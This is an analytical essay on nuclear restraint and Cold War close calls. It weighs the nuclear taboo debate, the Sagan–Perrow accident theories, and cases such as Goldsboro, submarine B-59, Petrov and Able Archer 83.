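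President Harry Truman may have allowed the atomic bombing of Hiroshima without understanding that it was a city. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman's main contribution was to leave the existing plans alone (Ross 2026, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*). He intervened once, to support Stimson in removing Kyoto from the list of targets. Wellerstein thinks that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima, which left Truman believing that Hiroshima was a military base. Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility* mentions a journal entry from the time in which Truman wrote that the target would be military personnel.

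The second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945 and seems to have taken Truman by surprise. The next day he ordered that no more be dropped without his permission, citing the horror of killing so many people. This may be the first case of nuclear restraint, and it came when no enemy could have retaliated in kind. But Japan had offered to surrender that same day, so Truman had less to gain from a third bomb than a week earlier.

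Wellerstein's account depends partly on what Truman probably believed, which is difficult to prove. If it is right, it is a problem for the claim that people reliably restrain dangerous technologies, because a leader can restrain a weapon only if he knows what his subordinates are about to do with it.

### The Baruch Plan and the arms race

The United States then had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and, for a short time, a chance to prevent an arms race. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with the uranium mines. Under the plan, no government could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its own bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones first, with detailed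 inspection later. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, and the plan failed.

Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, gives a further reason in the magazine Asterisk. He thinks neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a shared threat. He quotes the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, who was later certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, because Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The Soviet Union tested a weapon in August 1949. American intelligence had thought a test most likely in 1953 and possible no earlier than 1950.

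Two months after the Soviet test, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Most of its members hoped the United States would set an example by abstaining. Truman approved the work in January 1950.

The American stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, by Tannenwald's figures, and passed 31,000 in the late 1960s. The world total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, most of them Soviet. Neither government needed nearly this many weapons to destroy the other's cities. Some of the extra weapons were for attacking the enemy's weapons, so each side's new missiles gave the other more targets and a reason to add missiles too.

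The American war plan of 1961 shows what leaders were prepared to threaten. Daniel Ellsberg, then a consultant to the Pentagon, drafted a question for the White House to put to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, about how many people would die if they carried out their plan. By Ellsberg's account, they answered that 275 million people would die at once in the Soviet Union and China, and 325 million within six months. In a second answer, they added about 100 million deaths each in Eastern Europe, allied Western Europe (mostly from fallout), and neutral countries such as Finland and India. The total was around 600 million, or a fifth of the world's population. It left out deaths from fire and any Americans killed in Soviet retaliation.

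China was a target even if it had no part in starting the war. John Rubel, a defence official who attended a briefing on the plan, recalled that General David Shoup of the Marine Corps objected to this and that nobody else supported him. The Kennedy administration revised the plan so that a president could spare China. This was an improvement, but it came after the weapons and the plan were in place. About half of the projected deaths would have been among allies and neutrals, or in Eastern European countries with little say in Soviet policy, which makes this one of the largest harms to bystanders that any government has planned for.

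### What American leaders considered in three wars

Nobody carried out the plan. Fear of retaliation has been an obvious reason for the superpowers not to attack each other since about the late 1950s, when the United States began to be vulnerable to a Soviet nuclear reply. Tannenwald therefore looked at wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons with little fear of a nuclear reply, comparing Japan in 1945 with Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. If the enemy's weapons are the only thing that restrains leaders, we would expect the United States to have used nuclear weapons in the later wars, as it did in 1945.

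The Chinese army entered the Korean War in November 1950 and threatened American and allied forces with defeat. The Joint Chiefs advised against atomic weapons. They wanted to keep the small stockpile for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Other generals disagreed about the targets. Tannenwald points out that officers who favoured using the bomb were more likely to find targets than those who opposed it.

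During the Korean War, a dam on the Yalu River seemed a suitable target for a nuclear weapon. The air force chief of staff dropped the largest conventional bomb in the arsenal on it, barely damaged it, and reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy it. Dean Rusk, then a State Department official, recalled that Truman refused to use one. Diplomats had warned that much of the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and that using it on Asians again would look racist. But Truman's government did not completely rule out using it. In April 1951 it gave the commander in Korea authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

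Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with a different attitude. He thought nuclear weapons would be cheaper than conventional ones and suggested an area near Kaesong as a good target. His National Security Council discussed using the bomb seven times that spring. The minutes record him agreeing with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that "somehow or other the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons" had to go. Dulles admitted that world opinion then kept the United States from using the bomb, and he wanted to change that. In May the council approved a contingency plan for attacking China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so we don't know whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan.

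The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using any of its thousands of nuclear weapons. It could have struck ports, railways and airfields, and McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that nuclear strikes might have killed fewer people than the war did. He said that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had very little to do with the decision not to use them. Officials did worry that an expanded war would bring in the Chinese army. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Rusk, by then secretary of state, also found the weapons morally abhorrent. When North Vietnamese troops besieged the American base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, the local commander set up a secret group to study nuclear options, but Washington closed it down for fear of a leak.

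In 1969 Richard Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger and a few associates drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on mountain passes. A separate study considered using small nuclear weapons on the railways from China. Nixon cancelled the operation after huge anti-war protests that October. Kissinger later said the government had never considered using nuclear weapons in a concrete crisis, which Tannenwald thinks is an overstatement. She sees little reason to believe that Nixon would have held back if he could have used the weapons in secret.

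By the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. When the defence secretary asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell replied that "we're not going to let that genie loose". President George H. W. Bush had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even in response to an Iraqi chemical attack, although his officials kept their public threats vague and American and allied ships in the Gulf carried almost a thousand nuclear weapons.

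### Taboo, reputation or lack of use

Tannenwald concludes that a nuclear taboo developed over these decades and that the United States would probably have used nuclear weapons again without it. The table compares the recorded motives.

| Leaders | Did they think it wrong? | Did they fear other people's reaction? | Did they doubt the military value? | Did they fear a wider war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
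| Truman, Korea | Yes | Yes, among allies and in Asia | The Joint Chiefs did, some generals didn't | Yes, mainly early on |
| Eisenhower and Dulles, Korea | No | Yes, and they resented it | The Joint Chiefs did inside Korea, but not in China | Much less than they feared public opinion |
| Johnson's officials, Vietnam | McNamara and Rusk did | Yes | They disagreed | Yes, with China |
| Nixon, Vietnam | Apparently not | Yes, at home and abroad | His consultants did | He worried about relations with Moscow and Beijing |
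| Bush's officials, Gulf War | Many did | Yes, within the coalition | Conventional forces were enough | Not prominently |

Deterrence in the strict sense does not explain these cases well. Fear of a wider war partly explains the restraint in Korea and Vietnam, and it is related to deterrence because it was a fear of how powerful countries might respond.

Nuclear weapons' lack of military usefulness is a stronger rival explanation for their non-use than Tannenwald allows. Four scientists who advised the Pentagon, among them Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, concluded in a secret 1967 report that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam and that American bases would be badly exposed if the other side obtained some. Tannenwald writes that the desert suited small nuclear weapons in 1991, but Powell recalled in his memoirs that a study he ordered found it would take a considerable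 number of them to seriously damage one dispersed armoured division.

She answers some of this well, arguing that the taboo influenced military judgements about usefulness, because Truman's dislike of the bomb had slowed the training and planning that would have made it useful in Korea. Similarly, the United States had excellent conventional alternatives in 1991 partly because earlier governments had wanted to avoid relying on nuclear weapons. Her argument is plausible but hard to test, since one could use it to reinterpret almost any practical objection as a moral one.

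The political scientist T. V. Paul accepts most of her case studies but disputes the word "taboo". In *Taboo or tradition*, Paul (2010) argues that people who hold a taboo do not discuss breaking it, whereas governments with nuclear weapons have discussed using them in several crises and keep plans for doing so. He prefers the word "tradition". On his account, leaders hold back because everyone can see that the effects of a nuclear attack would be horrendous, so launching one would damage their country's reputation. He thinks the tradition only partly explains why no country without nuclear weapons has been attacked with them since 1945.

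Paul is right that Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon thought using nuclear weapons would be unwise because of how others would react, rather than morally wrong. Truman, McNamara and Rusk fit Tannenwald's account better. The two explanations depend partly on each other, because using the bomb would have done Eisenhower little harm if so many other people had not found it abhorrent. They have different implications for how long restraint will last. If restraint rests on reputation, a leader may abandon it when enough is at stake or when allies stop objecting. Paul thought in 2010 that changes in American, Russian, British and French nuclear doctrine were already weakening it.

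McNamara and Rusk described their moral objections mostly in later years, when such objections reflected well on them. Eisenhower and Dulles spoke privately, at the time, about an inhibition they wanted to destroy. Because they had no reason to invent it, their remarks are the best evidence that it existed.

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, adds that this inhibition arose largely from pressure by anti-nuclear campaigners, the United Nations and countries without the bomb. The American government did not create it, and in the 1950s its leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary, as other new weapons had.

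All three later wars are limited as evidence for the reliability claim, because using a few bombs in Korea or Vietnam would have been terrible for the victims but would not have threatened the survival of the United States unless the war spread. American leaders held back for reasons other than their own survival. The confrontations with the Soviet Union are a closer test, but a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly criticizes Tannenwald's later book for barely mentioning the Cuban missile crisis. Tannenwald's evidence is also almost entirely American, and she acknowledges that leaders in less open countries may be less sensitive to public disapproval.

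### Countries that did without the bomb

Countries have shown the most restraint in deciding whether to build nuclear weapons at all. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Robichaud notes that about a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued the bomb from the 1950s on, and that most forecasters at the time thought its spread was inevitable. They assumed that a country would build one as soon as it could.

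Most governments that considered building nuclear weapons decided that the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits, and other governments tried to ensure that they did. The United States promised to defend allies that did not build them, and the Soviet Union kept its allies from building their own. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries tightened their controls on nuclear equipment. Some countries seeking nuclear weapons also faced sanctions, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

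The small number of nuclear states results partly from restraint and partly from pressure. A country under American nuclear protection has not entirely rejected nuclear weapons, since it relies on American ones. Sweden and Switzerland are better examples of restraint because they gave up their plans for nuclear weapons without a formal American guarantee.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them after F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. It is the only country to have built a nuclear arsenal and then given it all up. The decision was easier because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. Critics have also suspected that the white government did not want to leave the bombs to its successors. Whatever the motives, the case shows that a country can give up nuclear weapons when it no longer sees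 much use for them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory, in return for economic help and security assurances. Russia has since invaded Ukraine, which must make such a bargain less attractive to anyone considering it now.

### Testing, and a missile that came back

Governments have also largely stopped testing. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996, about half of them American. Since then there have been ten known tests, if simultaneous explosions count as one: two by India and two by Pakistan in 1998, and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017.

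In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground, after fallout had alarmed the public. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force because several of the countries that must ratify it have not, though most of those countries have observed it anyway. The established nuclear powers gave up less than it might seem, because they had decades of test data and could still study their weapons with computers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

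One country's restraint does not bind others, as the history of the nuclear-powered missile shows. In 1957 the United States began Project Pluto to develop a cruise missile that would draw in air, heat it in an unshielded nuclear reactor and expel it for thrust. The missile would have flown just above the ground at about three times the speed of sound, dropping hydrogen bombs along its route. Its reactor would have irradiated people below, including any in allied countries it passed over. Engineers ran a full-scale engine for about five minutes in Nevada in May 1964, and the government cancelled the project that July.

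By then ballistic missiles could reach the Soviet Union faster and more cheaply. Nobody had a safe way to test Pluto in flight, and some officials thought it would provoke the Soviets into building their own. The cancellation was only partly an act of restraint, because the weapon had also lost most of its purpose.

The United States decided in 1964 that a nuclear-powered cruise missile was not worth building, but Russia later chose to develop one. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced the missile, called Burevestnik, and presented it as a way around American missile defences. An explosion on the White Sea coast in August 2019 killed at least five Russian nuclear specialists, and American officials linked it to an attempt to recover one of these missiles. In October 2025 Russia's chief of staff told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on nuclear power.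 Norwegian intelligence confirmed a launch from the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, but Russia is the only source for the distance and the reactor's performance.

### Where things stood in late 2026

In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026. That is some 83 percent below the 1986 peak, but much of the recent decline comes from dismantling warheads that had already been retired. Military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a summary of the same research, puts 2,100 to 2,200 of them on high alert.

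New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections of the other a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. President Donald Trump wants a replacement that includes China, which responds that its arsenal is much smaller.

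Restraint on nuclear testing is also under strain. In October 2025 Trump said he had told officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary explained a few days later that the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions. The American government has since accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 equivalent to ten tons of TNT, less than a thousandth of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) treats that claim as unconfirmed and calls an American assessment that Russia had tested in secret "contested".

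If the accusations are true, countries have shown less restraint on testing than it appears, and even false accusations may give others an excuse to resume. In October 2026 the American mission to the United Nations went further and called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Oddly, officials from the five nuclear powers that the 1968 treaty recognises had met in New York that same week to discuss their nuclear policies. CNN reported that China had proposed that it and the United States visit each other's weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this to the Association.

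On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) calls the language modest but welcome, and suggests that the three countries could start by notifying one another of missile launches. El Balad's *اتفاق ثلاثي بين أمريكا وروسيا والصين لخفض المخاطر النووية وزيادة إمدادات النفط* (2026) pointed out that the declaration gave no timetable for binding talks on reducing arsenals. The dialogue had not yet begun in December, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

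## False alarms, accidents and close calls

A nuclear war could begin without any leader wanting one. A bomb could go off in a plane crash, or a government could fire its missiles because it wrongly believed it was under attack. Events like these seem to have nearly happened several times during the Cold War. People who think humanity has been lucky rely heavily on these close calls, but many of them are also cited by people who think the danger is under control.

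### Which events count

The encyclopedia article *Nuclear close calls* counts bomber crashes and radar faults as well as deliberate threats. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, includes only cases in which somebody contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of a misjudgement or misunderstanding. It lists 13 cases from 1962 to 2002, four of them from the autumn of 1962, during or just after the Cuban missile crisis.

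Lewis and colleagues left accidents with the weapons themselves off Chatham House's list. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought each side had knowingly raised the stakes. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) cut the list from 13 cases to 12 for a wider audience. Bennett, in a chapter on using case studies to assess nuclear risk, counts 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered it, and separately 13 close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation. The totals therefore depend a good deal on what each compiler includes, and also on secrecy. Chatham House's list has no incident from China or North Korea, and Lewis and colleagues warn readers not to take this as a sign of safety.

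One incident that has been listed as a nuclear close call is better described as restraint, since it involved a leader's decision rather than a false alarm. Early in the 1973 war, after Egypt and Syria had taken Israel by surprise, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration. She refused, according to Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of her advisers. Her refusal when Israel was in serious trouble is evidence for the claim that people reliably restrain such technologies, although the details come mainly from Azaryahu's memory.

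### Sagan's test of two theories

The best-known study of American incidents is *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in which Waltz's opponent Scott Sagan used formerly classified records to test two theories about accidents in hazardous organisations.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have a serious accident eventually, however hard people try to prevent it. Their parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in.

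Researchers at Berkeley had meanwhile been studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had remarkably few accidents. They credited good organisation, and their view became known as high-reliability theory. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the theory's recommendations, including backup channels, authority for the people closest to a problem, a strong safety culture, constant training, and learning from near misses.

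The theories differ most clearly on backups. If three independent checks each miss one false alarm in ten, only one false alarm in a thousand gets past all of them. But if a single fault makes all three checks fail in one false alarm out of fifty, about one in 48 gets through, and a fourth check with the same weakness would hardly help.

*Nuclear close calls* describes a false alarm at the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers and missiles. On 24 November 1961, its headquarters lost contact with the air defence command and several early-warning radar sites at the same moment. The lines were supposed to be independent, so losing all of them looked like the start of an attack. But they all passed through one relay station in Colorado, which had broken down. A bomber flying near the radar base at Thule in Greenland confirmed that nothing had happened there.

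The bomber was a useful backup that day, but keeping a nuclear-armed bomber near the radar was also dangerous. On 21 January 1968, a bomber monitoring the same radar caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off without causing a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion close to the base could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft monitoring it, which would have looked very much like a Soviet attack to officers in the United States.

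Sagan also found that alerts undid some normal precautions. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

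On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the American pilot Charles Maultsby got lost near the North Pole and flew his U-2 spy plane into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased him, and two American fighters took off to escort him home. Because American forces were on alert, the American fighters carried nuclear missiles instead of their usual ones. Each fighter pilot was alone in his cockpit and could physically fire one, so his discipline was the only control. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later asked President Kennedy whether Soviet forces could easily have mistaken Maultsby's plane for a nuclear bomber.

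Sagan chose a hard test for Perrow's theory, because American nuclear forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and an apparently excellent safety record. He still concluded that the theory explained the incidents better. The conference paper *Limits of safety* gives three reasons: extra safety devices create hidden common faults, tight coupling spreads failures quickly, and people with interests to protect don't learn properly from accidents.

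Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied that Sagan had made a straw man of their work, because they had described how some organisations avoid accidents and never promised that any could avoid them for ever. This is a reasonable complaint. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because decades without a serious accident do not refute a prediction that one will happen eventually.

### Two bombs over North Carolina

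Just after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber with a fuel leak broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. It was carrying two hydrogen bombs, each with the explosive power of almost four million tons of TNT. Five of the eight crew members survived.

One bomb behaved much as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. The plane's break-up pulled out the pins that kept the bomb inert, its timers ran, its parachute opened, and it produced a firing signal when it landed. A switch that the crew had to turn from "safe" to "arm" was still on "safe" and blocked the signal. The other bomb fell without a working parachute and buried itself in a muddy field.

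The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in the 1960s that five of the first bomb's six safety devices had failed. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, corrected him in a secret 1969 memo that became public in 2013. Jones counted four devices, three of which had given no protection, so one ordinary low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the break-up was credible, and *Nuclear close calls* quotes his view that it could have caused a nuclear explosion.

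Searchers found the second bomb's switch in the "arm" position. According to records released in 2014, the impact had turned the switch and damaged its contacts, and the bomb had never started the battery it needed to explode because its parachute hadn't opened. Some accounts make this bomb sound like the more dangerous one because of the switch's position.

Several devices were supposed to keep the first bomb safe, but by the time it landed its safety depended on one switch, which worked as its designers intended. Military planners had wanted much better odds than one switch could guarantee. Lewis and colleagues report that in 1957 a Pentagon weapons office wanted the chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding accidentally during its ten-year life to be below one in ten million. Two years earlier, an army study had suggested that a one in 125 chance of an accidental atomic explosion in the United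 States each year would be acceptable, which comes to almost 8 percent over a decade.

An explosion at Goldsboro would have killed many people, but it would have threatened humanity only if American commanders had mistaken it for an attack.

### Submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent four submarines towards Cuba. According to Lewis and colleagues, each carried three nuclear torpedoes, though most crew accounts mention only one. The US government told the Soviet government that American ships would drop small practice charges to make submarines surface, but the Soviet government did not tell the captains.

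American destroyers found B-59 on 27 October and dropped the charges. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did not know what the explosions meant. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio team on board, recalled him shouting that war might already have started and that they would "blast them now". In Orlov's account, Vasili Arkhipov persuaded the captain to wait for orders, perhaps with help from the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. The submarine surfaced, and nobody fired.

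During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 needed the agreement of three senior officers to fire its nuclear weapon, according to Lewis and colleagues, while two were enough on the other submarines. The third officer was Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be travelling on B-59. He is popularly credited with preventing nuclear war by voting against firing, but nobody has produced a record of a vote or of a formal order to fire. The story that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, angrily threatened to use the weapon comes from a single witness, whose account appeared forty years later.

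Arkhipov himself placed the dangerous moment later, after the submarine had surfaced. In a 1997 talk, which the National Security Archive published in English in 2022, he described American aircraft flying low over the submarine, blinding the men on the bridge with searchlights and firing their guns nearby. He thought a captain could easily have taken this for an attack, dived and used his weapons.

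The two versions differ on how close B-59 came to firing, but in both, a few exhausted men had to judge whether a war had begun without knowing what their government knew. On another submarine, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to ready the torpedoes, mainly because he feared the political officer would report him for hesitating. He seems not to have intended to fire, but an American captain who detected the preparations could not have known that.

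### Alarms from a test tape and a chip

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, checked the early-warning radars directly, found no missiles, and called the alarm false within minutes.

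The usual explanation for the 1979 false alarm is that somebody left a training tape in the computer. Lewis and colleagues repeat this but also cite a congressional audit, which found that simulated attack data had got into the live warning system. By the audit's account, more of the blame lies with an arrangement that let tests and real warnings share equipment. A similar error had occurred in October 1962, when a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape just as a satellite came into view. If the command had learned fully from that mistake, it should not have been able to repeat it on a larger scale 17 years later.

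On the night of 3 June 1980, General William Odom rang Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to tell him that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom rang again to correct the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from notifying President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that no other warning system had detected anything. Popular accounts often attach this story to the 1979 alarm, but it fits the June 1980 date.

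A faulty computer chip caused this alarm. To check that its communication lines worked, NORAD constantly sent out messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. This is a very strong example for Perrow, because the check on the warning system produced the false warning. But high-reliability theorists can point out that other sensors exposed the mistake both times.

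### Petrov's five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering another officer's shift at the Soviet satellite warning centre on the night of 25 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov's instructions were to pass the warning on at once, which would have left Soviet leaders eight to ten minutes to respond. He noticed that five missiles was unusually few for a first strike and that the system could not show him their trails. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, but he could not be sure until 15 to 20 minutes later. He later said the satellite had probably picked up reflected sunlight.

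Petrov had no authority to launch anything, though many retellings have him refusing to press a button. He was deciding what to report. For a report of an attack to lead to a launch, other officers would have had to believe it, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would have had to give the order. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that someone higher up might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that a satellite alarm was only a preliminary signal and that commanders would have looked for confirmation from ground radars. Petrov probably did not save the world single-handed, but he removed one cause of a possible disaster at a bad time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people.

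He did not show restraint in the strict sense, either. He thought there was no attack, so he had no reason to want a nuclear launch. False alarms mostly test whether people can find out the truth in time. A leader who would never start a nuclear war might still believe a false report and order a launch, thinking it was retaliation.

### Was there a war scare in 1983?

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO practised its procedures for launching nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence was already running Operation RYAN, a programme to spot preparations for a Western surprise attack, and Soviet planners had long worried that an exercise might conceal such an attack. Robert McFarlane, the American national security adviser, later said such concerns led officials to drop President Reagan's part in the exercise.

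Lewis and colleagues treat the exercise as a close call. They cite messages in which Moscow wrongly told its spies in London that American bases had gone on alert. They also cite signs that the chief of the Soviet General Staff moved to a wartime bunker and put some forces on higher alert.

The historian Simon Miles rejects most of this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He used records from the Soviet Union's former allies, whose intelligence services worked closely with Moscow. He found that they knew the exercise as a yearly routine and that RYAN was still being built, and he found no evidence that Soviet leaders had expected an attack that week. He argues that the story came from a few sources, above all Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who was spying for Britain. American intelligence agencies similarly judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of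 imminent war.

Nate Jones, who spent years getting documents on the exercise released, takes the opposite view. He relies partly on a secret 1990 review by a presidential advisory board, which criticised the 1984 judgement and concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. In 2021, after Miles's article appeared, the State Department published a letter by Leonard Perroots, who had been the senior intelligence officer for the American air force in Europe. Perroots wrote that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert during the exercise and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

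If Perroots was right, the Soviet reaction went well beyond routine. That doesn't mean anyone in Moscow was about to order an attack, because cautious commanders might ready their aircraft in case the exercise was cover for a real one. Miles is more convincing about what Soviet leaders intended, and Jones about what some of their forces did. The danger would then have come mainly from how the Americans responded. Perroots advised against raising the American alert to match, and the 1990 review found that he and his colleagues had been right by instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviets might be.

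### The case that the safeguards worked

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the Brink”—Really?*, disputes the idea that luck has kept the world from nuclear war. He rated 37 known episodes, including crises and technical incidents, from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He thinks the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with few exceptions, been careful and responsible. He has since defended deterrence more broadly, and Nonfiction.fr's *The past and future of nuclear deterrence* reports his view that nuclear weapons have helped to preserve peace. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also doubtful about nuclear alarmism and suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

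After the 1979 alarm, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated false alerts in the American warning system. They found that between January 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's officers held 3,703 routine conferences about signals from their sensors. The officers had to assess a possible threat 147 times, and only a handful of those cases went on to the next level of alert. None reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president. This is some evidence that the safeguards were not failing badly, because we would expect more signals to have got further if they had been.

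Oleg Penkovsky's case is also less frightening than it first appears. Penkovsky was a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, and his handlers had given him a telephone signal to use if a Soviet attack was imminent. The signal came after his arrest in October 1962. Gervase Cowell, his British handler, guessed that the Soviets had broken the code, and he disobeyed his instructions by telling nobody. Lewis and colleagues see this as good individual judgement. But Penkovsky's American handler followed the rules and passed the warning on, and his superiors made further checks rather than going to war.

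Tertrais's critics can reply that 18 months of American alarms are weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis. Officers were inclined to doubt their screens in November 1979 because nobody had a particular reason to expect an attack, whereas the captain of B-59 had good reason to expect one. The statistics also cover only the United States. There are no comparable figures for the Soviet system, and Valery Yarynich, its former head of nuclear command and control, regarded its warning technology as unreliable.

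### Telling luck from control

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, one of the Chatham House researchers, thinks most scholars wrongly treat survival as proof of control. He argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that people have become overconfident about managing nuclear crises and have failed to learn from past ones. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he complains that scholarship has left out the role of luck, which political and military leaders have long admitted. Dean Acheson, who advised Kennedy during the Cuban crisis, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

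Pelopidas attributes a good outcome to luck when it was not produced by the measures that the people in charge had taken to control their weapons, rather than simply because it was unlikely. If officers follow a procedure for checking radars and discover that an alarm is false, control has worked. If the outcome depends on something outside the procedures, or on somebody disobeying them, it is luck, even if that person acts wisely.

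Tertrais could answer that armed forces choose and train officers for their judgement, so a sensible officer is part of the system. This is fair if most officers in the same post would have done the same. It is less convincing for Petrov, who was covering for somebody else and later said that his colleagues, as professional soldiers, would have been more likely to follow orders. Schelling's point about who happens to be in the room applies to him and also to Arkhipov, who could equally well have been on another submarine.

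Avoiding a disaster once is only weak evidence that the safeguard was strong. Suppose we don't know whether the last barrier to a disaster fails once in a thousand times or every other time. Seeing it hold once favours the safer estimate by only about two to one. Ten successes under the same conditions would favour it by about a thousand to one, but nobody has seen ten crises like B-59's. Optimists and pessimists can therefore accept every known fact about an event and still disagree about what would usually happen next. They would need evidence about the barrier itself to settle the disagreement.

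| Event | Why it looks like control | Why it looks like luck | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | The last switch worked as its designers intended | Three of four devices gave no protection | Tests of how often such switches fail when an aircraft breaks up |
| B-59, 1962 | Officers consulted and did not fire | Arkhipov was on board by chance, and Moscow had not passed on the warning | The submarine's written orders and log, and evidence of whether the crew readied the nuclear torpedo |
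| NORAD, 1979 | Officers checked other sensors, as they were supposed to | The alarm came at a calm time | Records of how officers handled false alarms during crises |
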